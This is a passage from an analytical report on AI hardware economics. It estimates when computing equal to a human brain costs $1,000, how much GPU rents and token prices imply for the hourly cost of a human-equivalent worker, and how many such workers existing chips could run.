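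Three years of data therefore contain only one big change of generation, and the growth rate depends on how one fits the trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, rather than 49%. A longer comparison supports the faster figure, though it uses only two products. Epoch AI found Nvidia's GB300 to be about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which over nine years is again a doubling every 1.7 years.

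### Why the published rates differ

Some of the disagreement is about which number format to use when counting operations. A chip can store a number in 32 bits, 16, or as few as 4, and it does more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. AI developers have moved to shorter numbers over time, so counting operations in the current format shows faster progress than counting only 32-bit operations. Bergal (2019) found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends in its own data and suspected that Bergal's fastest result came from having too few chips, apparently nine.

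The 2026 estimate handles this by counting bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long gets the same score at both lengths.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on which chips are counted and how they are weighted. Epoch AI's 2022 study weighted GPUs equally, regardless of sales. It found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs commonly used in AI research, but every 2.95 years for the chips with the best price-performance in each month. Export rules also affect the average in the spending-weighted series. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on sales to China, and buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, although it delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100.

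Hardware prices also include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e has the best price-performance that Epoch AI reports, 2.6 times the average at the end of 2025. But Google designs that chip for its own use, so Epoch AI counted what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the price Nvidia's customers pay also includes Nvidia's margin.

All of these series use the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Real programs run slower because processors wait for data from memory or other chips. If a program reaches 40% of the peak, each useful operation costs two and a half times as much as it would at peak speed.

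A chip also needs a server with ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. A server with eight H100s costs 25 to 40 million rupees in India, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. That is about $280,000 to $440,000 at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar. Eight chips alone cost $208,000 at Epoch AI's 2025 price, so the whole server costs roughly 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as its chips, not counting the building.

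### The price at the end of 2025, and the year it reaches $1,000

At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives 8.75 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost:

10¹⁵ ÷ (8.75 × 10¹⁰) ≈ $11,400

For the price to fall to $1,000, price-performance has to rise 11.4-fold, or about 3.5 doublings. At 1.7 years per doubling, that would take six years, until around the end of 2031. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power and for two slower rates, Epoch AI's 2022 figure and Bergal's slowest.

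| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Price of the chips, end of 2025 | $1,000 if doubling takes 1.7 years | $1,000 if doubling takes 2.46 years | $1,000 if doubling takes 4.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | $1,100 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | $11,400 | 2031 | 2034 | 2041 |
| 10¹⁶ | $114,000 | 2037 | 2042 | 2056 |
| 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million | 2043 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 10¹⁸ | $11.4 million | 2048 | 2059 | 2085 |
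| 10²² | $114 billion | 2071 | 2091 | 2143 |

With Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, the date for 10¹⁵ falls between late 2030 and early 2034. The brain estimate changes the date much more, because each factor of ten in it adds 5.6 years at the fastest rate in the table and almost 15 at the slowest. The lower rows assume that a trend measured over three or fifteen years will continue for several decades, so they are a rough guide to how far away those machines are.

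The prices in the table are probably too low, because they cover only the chips and assume peak speed. If a server costs twice as much as its chips and runs at half its peak speed, every price is four times as high and each date comes two doublings later, which is 3.4 years at the fastest rate. Dividing by 16 may also overstate the 16-bit speed of the newest chips, since a chip can reach its highest bit-operation score with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers and do less well at 16 bits.

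### What it costs to rent

An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. By that estimate, the hourly rent for one H100 is the price of running brain-equivalent hardware for an hour. The rent covers the server, the electricity and the owner's profit.

H100 rents fell for more than two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a price page from a chip-industry research firm, shows one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint then rose almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March 2026. In April the range was $2.10 to $2.70.

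Later figures come from other series, and joining them to this one would create false price movements. SemiAnalysis' own composite index, which mixes contracts with short-term rentals and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March while the one-year rate rose sharply. Rental firms tend to keep their posted rates unchanged for long periods, even when they have no chips left to rent.

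In mid-October 2026, the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 was $2.74 in an index of completed rentals from smaller cloud companies, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The most recent reading, from 28 November 2026, is $2.95 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which calls it an "implied" price and does not name the index. Such figures are imprecise. For Nvidia's newer B300, the same article gave $10.85 an hour, but four days earlier an index from the start-up Liquid Compute gave $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

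GPU rents rose during 2026, though their level is less clear. Between January and October, the H100's rent rose 35% and the H200's rose 160%, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Outside the largest cloud companies, the H100's rent rose another 6.7% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

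Renting 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $2.95 an hour. At that rate, hardware that matches the brain costs about 30 cents an hour if the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, $30 if it performs 10¹⁶ and $295 if it performs 10¹⁷. For $20, an hour's wage, one could rent almost 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Hardware at Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is therefore already much cheaper per hour than a worker, about four years before the earliest likely date for the $1,000 machine.

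### Better value and higher rents at the same time

The rent on an old chip can rise even as new chips offer more for the money, because renters pay for computing they can use now, while buyers pay for years of future use and may wait months for delivery. Suppose a company needs more capacity this week. A Blackwell chip may offer twice as much computing per dollar as an H100, but if the next one won't arrive until July, the company will bid for the H100s that are already running.

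This is roughly what happened in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Demand had grown faster than supply, especially demand from AI systems that work through long tasks and use far more tokens than a chatbot. Most people in the industry had instead expected H100 rents to collapse when Blackwell arrived.

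Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects because the expected returns had fallen too low, which kept computers off the rental market.

The two trends also cover mostly different periods. Epoch AI's purchase series stops at the end of 2025, just before server prices rose sharply, and it would have missed much of the increase anyway because it covers chips, not servers. Computing power per dollar may have improved more slowly in 2026 than the 1.7-year trend implies, or not at all. The table has chips for a 10¹⁴ brain reaching $1,000 in 2026, but this may not have happened yet.

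### How the old forecasts did

Moravec's forecast has held up well. He expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, before 2030. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That nearly matches his brain estimate if one instruction counts as one FLOP, and is three times the estimate under Grace's conversion. Adjusting for inflation makes his forecast look slightly better, because $1,000 in 1998 was worth about twice as much as in 2025.

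This test is generous to Moravec, however. He was counting the instructions of an ordinary computer, which can do anything from sorting names to running a robot, whereas AI chips in data centres reached his number by doing one kind of low-precision arithmetic extremely fast. He got the price of raw computing right partly because the industry found a cheaper kind of computing than the one he was extrapolating.

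Kurzweil was far too optimistic about the price of computing. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. At the start of 2023 it bought 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 570 times less, and at the end of 2025 it still bought 230 times less than he had predicted. In 2005 he forecast 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by around 2020. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, it will reach the 2001 figure in 2039 and the 2005 figure in 2037. Both forecasts would then be about sixteen years too early, because growth did not speed up as he expected. The date returns to the mid-2020s only with the much lower brain estimate he has used since, 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

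Kurzweil's 2024 figure for price-performance, half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, is nearly six times the average implied by Epoch AI's data. The difference may come from the kind of operation he counted. For Google's TPU v6e, Epoch AI's score works out to 4.5 × 10¹¹ operations per second per dollar with 8-bit numbers, which is close to his figure. The same book's doubling time of sixteen months is just outside the fast end of Epoch AI's interval.

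Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap was closer on the rate. According to Epoch AI's summary of earlier work, they found a doubling time of 1.7 years for instructions per dollar and 2.3 years for FLOP/s per dollar. The second figure falls within Epoch AI's interval for GPUs from 2006 to 2021. At the end of 2025, the chips for their spiking neural network emulation, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, still cost about $11 million, and those for their electrophysiological model cost $114 billion.

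AI Impacts' record is mixed. In 2015 it thought the price of computing had been falling tenfold every four years, but in 2017 it found a recent rate of tenfold every ten to sixteen years. Growth of 49% a year in computing per dollar falls between the two, at tenfold in a little under six years. The 2017 forecast puts only a quarter of its probability after 2040, so it is hard to prove wrong, but it can be partly checked. At the end of 2025, $2.6 million of chips supplied 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough for most of the range of brain estimates in its main calculation. The result is less favourable at rental prices. In November 2026, $100 an hour rented 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is above the bottom of the range but only a tenth of the top. By either measure, hardware met the $100-an-hour test for the lower brain estimates well before 2040, but it is still far from meeting it for an emulation of the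 brain's chemistry.

### What could bend the trend

Prices could fall faster for a while without better engineering. If competition cut Nvidia's margins until its customers paid what Google pays for the TPU v6e, the average dollar would buy up to 2.6 times as much computing. That equals a little over two years of progress at the current rate, but it could happen only once. The real gain would probably be smaller, because outside buyers must pay someone a margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, and those sales should show how large that margin is.

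Memory could slow the fall in price even if processors keep improving. An AI chip needs fast memory to supply its processors with data, and SemiAnalysis reported that this memory was in short supply in 2026, as was capacity on one of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips.

Power and buildings limit how many chips can run. Analysts at S&P Global Energy estimate that the GPU servers manufacturers expect to ship will alone require more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030, roughly the output of 60 large nuclear reactors. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that borrowing to build those data centres is becoming more expensive and that local opposition to them is growing. These pressures affect the price of renting chips before the price of buying them.

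Electricity also becomes a larger share of the hourly cost as chips get cheaper. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a small amount compared with the chip's rental price of $2.95 an hour. But a $1,000 machine that runs for three years costs only 4 cents an hour to buy, so if it drew as much power as an H100, its electricity would cost more than its hardware. Energy efficiency is improving more slowly than price. Sun and colleagues (2019), whose data Epoch AI used, found that GPUs' FLOP/s per watt doubled every three to four years. At that rate, the electricity for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost about 2 cents an hour by the end of 2031.

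The laws of physics allow chips to become far more energy-efficient. At 700 watts, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. One FLOP involves many bits, but even if it erased 10,000 of them, the chip would still use about 20,000 times the minimum. Chipmakers will probably run into practical problems much sooner, such as shrinking transistors and removing the heat they produce.

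## Does the price of the hardware tell us the price of a human-equivalent worker?

The price of the hardware is only a loose guide to the price of a human-equivalent worker. Hardware that matches Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's speed rents for $2.95 an hour, but how much work it does in that hour depends on its software. The worker costs less than the hardware comparison implies if the model needs fewer operations for a task than a brain uses, and more if it needs more operations.

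Software can change the price quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Over the same eight months, chip performance per dollar would have risen by about 30% if it doubled every 1.7 years.

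### Training once, running many copies

Training is a one-off cost, but a large one. In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), a university research group estimates the training cost of a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus. It assumes 10²⁶ FLOP, on H100 chips that run at 40% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

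70 million × $1.50 ≈ $105 million

At the November 2026 rent of $2.95, the same run would cost about $207 million. Both figures leave out data, staff and failed experiments.

The training cost per hour of work depends on how much work the copies do before a better model replaces them. Spread over 100 million hours, $207 million adds about $2 an hour. Over a billion hours, it adds about 20 cents. Training is still a significant expense for developers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's computing capacity went to running models and the rest went to training and experiments. Token prices have to cover these costs eventually, so they can be well above the cost of running the model. They can also be below it for a while if a developer is trying to win customers.

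### Hardware that is cheap before the software arrives

A hardware overhang exists when the hardware needed to run some kind of software is cheap and plentiful before anyone has written the software. If someone found a way tomorrow to do a person's work with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each worker would cost about $2.95 an hour from the first day, and the owner of a large data centre could start thousands at once. If the program needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s instead, each worker would cost $2,950 an hour. Falling chip prices alone would take about twelve years to bring that down to $20, so employers and governments would have time to prepare.

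So far, AI's history looks more like the reverse, with ideas arriving before the hardware needed to exploit them. As MIT FutureTech points out, Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of an English text from statistics, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, in 1957. Neither could have afforded to train a modern model. 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money on ENIAC, an American army computer from 1946, and $12 billion on the Titan supercomputer of 2012. The group also argues that researchers with more computing power would have found the missing ideas sooner. If that's right, software tends to follow soon after the hardware it needs, so a large overhang has little time to build up.

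Training can still create its own overhang, because it takes far more computing power than running one copy. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the resources used to train a model can be "repurposed to run millions of instances of it". A developer that had trained its first human-equivalent worker would already own the machines to run many copies of it.

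### Measuring work in tokens

One can price a worker by counting the tokens a model uses to complete tasks, which avoids guessing what the brain does. In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out two conversion rates between tokens and human work. For one, it assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over an eight-hour day.

The other rate comes from METR, an organisation that gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people take on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which is 3 to 33 times as many as at thinking speed.

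GPT-5's output cost $10 per million tokens, so at the METR rate, a task that takes a person an hour cost $1 to $10. A software engineer would charge $50 to $100 for the same task. At the thinking-speed rate, an hour's 30,000 tokens would cost only 30 cents, but that assumes one of GPT-5's tokens is worth as much as a token of human thought. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The METR rate is better evidence for the price of work because it comes from completed tasks, although all of them involve software.

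The same figures show that the price of work can differ greatly from the price of hardware that matches a brain's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce each token. At that rate, a task that takes a person an hour requires between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, whereas a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. GPT-5 therefore needs between a sixth and a 360th as many operations as the brain on these tasks. Chips run well below their peak speed, however, which offsets some of this advantage. An H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak. The task would then occupy one H100 for between 17 seconds and 100 minutes, and renting the chip for that time would cost between 1 cent and $5.

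By the same count, the computing that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could instead complete between 170 million and 10 billion such tasks.

METR's own cost figures for AI agents are similar. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Compute as People*, by the blogger Milkweed, quotes METR's finding that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would cost to pay an engineer $143.61 an hour for the same task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, an eight-hour run cost about $123 for an agent and about $1,855 for a human expert. But an agent may not produce as much in eight hours as a researcher does, and the 80% figure leaves out failed runs.

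These prices apply only to tasks the model can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee.

### The same hour at late-2026 prices

By autumn 2026, token prices varied enormously between models. The table multiplies several models' output prices by the 100,000 to one million tokens GPT-5 uses for an hour's software task. The OpenAI prices come from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) and date from 24 September, except the GPT-5 price, which is from 2025. The DeepSeek price comes from *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) and dates from 23 September. The Claude Fable price comes from the essay *Commodifying thinking*.

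| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of an hour's task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | $0.12 to $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.96 | $0.40 to $4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | $10 | $1 to $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $2 to $20 |
| Claude Fable | $50 | $5 to $50 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $180 | $18 to $180 |

A strong model can therefore cost more per hour of work than GPT-5 did a year earlier, and the most expensive one can cost more than an engineer. But the table assumes that every model uses as many tokens as GPT-5, and newer models may use fewer. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that a typical computer-use task takes Astra about 40 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. These times come from OpenAI's own simulations and don't show how many tokens either model used.

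The table also leaves out input, which can make up most of an agent's bill. An agent has to reread its instructions and much of its earlier work at each step. On RE-Bench, agents read about 29 million tokens in eight hours and wrote only half a million. DeepSeek V4 Pro charges $1.32 per million input tokens, so a run with those counts would cost:

29 × $1.32 + 0.5 × $3.96 ≈ $40

That is $5 an hour, a third of the original cost. About 95% of it pays for input, though discounts for text the model has already read could cut it a lot. Counting only the output would have given an estimate of $2.

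### How fast the same performance gets cheaper

Researchers agree that the price of a given level of performance is falling but disagree widely about the rate. Epoch AI once estimated that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. That estimate compares prices per token and mostly uses data from before models began to write out long chains of reasoning, so it misses the cost of the extra tokens. Epoch AI has since said that the estimate isn't ideal evidence, partly because models may have trained on the test questions.

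Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid the first problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens a model used by the lowest price on offer, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, is the closest of the three to paid work. The cost there also fell about 5-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the true change could be anything from a modest rise to a 32-fold fall.

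Little of the decline in the same data comes from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.4 a year to cheaper chips, a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, and much of the rest to competition between sellers. A forecast of the price of work based only on chip prices would have missed most of the fall.

In September 2026, Epoch AI announced that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Its researchers Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached each level of performance since 2023.

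*The Price of Intelligence* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and found that the price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The entire fall happened in 2025, almost all of it because better models arrived at similar prices. The estimated decline is even slower without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

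The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also gave a rate for the price per completed task. Zhu withdrew it in November because the data could not establish any decline. Two of the three ways of calculating the revised figure give a rise and one gives a fall, and every interval includes zero. The token counts are a weakness because they come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, so they can't be used to test that figure.

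| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | price at a fixed benchmark score | 2023 to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Epoch AI, per task | cheapest way to reach a level of performance | since 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu, per token | average price across models at a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
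| Zhu, per task | average cost of a test suite at a fixed capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | unclear |

Part of the gap arises because the higher figures are for a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's average includes every model on sale. But the price per token of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 each year, so this doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu's period also starts later, and prices may have fallen more slowly by then.

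### New abilities start out expensive

The newest abilities are getting more expensive, even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. In their example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

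In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the hourly price of an AI worker. He used METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours a person would need. He read the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending on tokens.

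The chart implies a steady $120 an hour for a person. An AI model's hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls its sweet spot, beyond which each further gain in task length costs more. The models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their sweet spots, but far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as the engineer's rate. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Epoch AI's $1 to $10 is therefore a price for work well within a model's abilities.

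Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, and concluded that hourly costs were probably rising exponentially. His evidence for a trend is limited because the chart has few models and he did not plot their costs against their release dates. METR had also estimated some of the OpenAI prices from an older model, so those could be several times too high.

Epoch AI replied that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, and that the price of each ability falls quickly afterwards. If the first system to do a certain job costs $50,000 each time and the price falls 10-fold a year, the job costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI also cautioned that much of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and that heavily distilled models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.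 It added that models below a certain size may not work well as agents.

Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different stages in the life of the same ability. For forecasting, the important quantity is the delay between the first demonstration that a machine can do a job and the day it does the job for less than a person. It follows from the starting price and the rate of decline:

years of delay = log(first price ÷ human price) ÷ log(yearly factor by which the price falls)

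If the first human-equivalent worker costs 100 times a person's wage, its cost would take about two years to fall to that wage at 10-fold a year, three years at 5-fold, and nine years at Zhu's rate. A shortage of chips could lengthen the delay. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that scarce computing could push up the price of the best models while ordinary users move to smaller ones.

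### From an attempt to finished work

An employer pays for finished work, and a model's first attempt often isn't good enough. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, uses this formula:

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens used ÷ share of answers that are correct

If a model succeeds on half its attempts and each attempt costs $5, a successful answer costs $10 on average. METR uses this 50% success rate to define its time horizons. Longer reasoning raises the success rate but uses more tokens. Agents use still more because they plan, call tools and correct their own mistakes. Quartz (2026) reported a Stanford finding that coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat.

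The formula assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free. Usually a person has to check, so the cost of checking belongs in it too:

cost of a finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a model's attempt at a task costs $5 in tokens and succeeds half the time. An engineer paid $75 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each attempt, or an hour to do the task alone. The finished task costs an average of $47.50 with the model and $75 without it. Free tokens would save only $10 of the $47.50, while raising the success rate to 90% would save about $21. If each check took half an hour, the finished task would cost $85, more than if the engineer did it alone. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large fall in token prices may barely change the price of work that someone has to check carefully. The calculation also holds only if every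 attempt is equally likely to succeed, whereas a model that misunderstood a task once is likely to misunderstand it again.

Failures matter even more on long jobs. In Margot Stakenborg's *Agent economics* (2026), an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows in proportion to it. Suppose an agent costs $5 for each hour of work attempted and succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Before counting any cost of checking its work, it is cheaper than a $75-an-hour engineer only on tasks of up to about 3.9 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper would raise that limit to 7.2 hours. If it instead stayed at the original price but succeeded at half of two-hour tasks, the limit would be 7.8 hours. Costs rise most steeply for agents that have to start again after every failure. An agent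 that saved its progress and tested each stage would lose only the last stage when something went wrong, so its costs would rise much more slowly.

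## How many human-equivalent workers could today's computers run?

Existing computers could run from about 16,000 to about 7 billion human-equivalent workers, depending on the estimation method. The low figure is based on reusing the computing behind a single training run and assumes that each worker needs as many operations as a brain. The high figure is based on the world's newest AI chips and assumes that a token from a model is worth as much as a token of human thought. Both figures apply only to tasks a model can do.

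### The world's chips, divided by a brain

The simplest method is to divide the world's computing stock by an estimate of the brain's speed. Analysts measure the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled that year.

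If one H100 matches one brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the world's AI chips have the computing power of 20 million brains. That number rises to 2 billion, a quarter of the human population, at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10¹³ FLOP/s) and falls to 200,000 at the high end (10¹⁷ FLOP/s). If developers had to emulate the voltages and currents inside each cell, which would take 10²² FLOP/s per brain, the same chips could run two brains.

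The number of chips is much more certain than the number of brains they could run, but it also needs adjusting. Chips take months to install, so Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this unit compares chips by their theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, so the number of brains doubles if 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough. But chips running models reach only a fraction of their peak speed, which more than cancels that gain.

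No single organisation controls the whole stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. Together the five used about 6 million. Much of the rest serves smaller developers or runs other programs, such as those that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

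### OpenAI's tokens, divided by a day's work

The second method divides the number of tokens that models produce by the number that a day of human work takes. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in October 2025, after estimating the company's output in two ways.

One estimate of OpenAI's daily token volume started from its hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day after allowing for idle processors. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for business customers who connect their own software to the model, which gave 20 trillion tokens a day. The combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

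An eight-hour day at the speed of human thought takes 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would supply 80 million workers. GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day on METR's software tasks, and at that rate the same number would supply between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million workers, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. But OpenAI was already using these tokens to serve its customers, so it would have had to switch off ChatGPT to put all 7 million workers on its own projects.

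The brain method gives a far smaller number for the same computers:

10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers is about 60 times the 116,000 figure, although Epoch rounds that figure to 100,000 and describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own. A factor of three comes from working hours, because chips can run all day and cover three eight-hour shifts. The remaining factor of 20 comes from the operations needed for each hour of work. Seven million workers sharing 10²⁵ FLOP per day get about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ each, while a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 2.9 × 10¹⁹ in eight hours.

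The 116,000 figure also accounts for idle processors, but the worldwide figure of 20 million brains does not. With the same adjustment, the worldwide figure falls to about 5 million.

The token method is the better guide to work that models already do, but it can't be applied to work that no model can do yet, because there are no tokens to count. To estimate how many copies of a future, fully human-equivalent system today's chips could run, a forecaster has to guess how much computing power each copy would need. An estimate of the brain's computing power is one of the few starting points for that guess.

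### What the newest chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a much larger set of chips could write. The estimate covered the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, of two versions, sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing. Epoch assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that every user received at least 35 tokens a second.

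The number of workers depends heavily on context length, the amount of text the model has to take into account. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. The table converts these speeds into workers at the same conversion rates as before.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 a day | Workers at 240,000 a day (thinking speed) |
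|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 million | 54 million | 180 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million | 2.2 billion |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 220 million | 2.2 billion | 7.2 billion |

The 7.2 billion in the bottom corner of the table is the least believable number. It combines short requests, typical of a chatbot, with the assumption that a model needs no more tokens than a person's thoughts would take for the same work. Agents need longer requests because they reread their earlier work. Epoch AI cites evidence that a coding agent's average request has about 25,000 tokens of input, and some sessions reach several hundred thousand. The first two rows and the two METR columns fit that kind of work best, and they give between 5 million and 650 million workers.

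These workers have limited ability. Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so using exchange rates measured on GPT-5 is reasonable, but the two models may use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A larger and more capable model would generate fewer tokens on the same chips.

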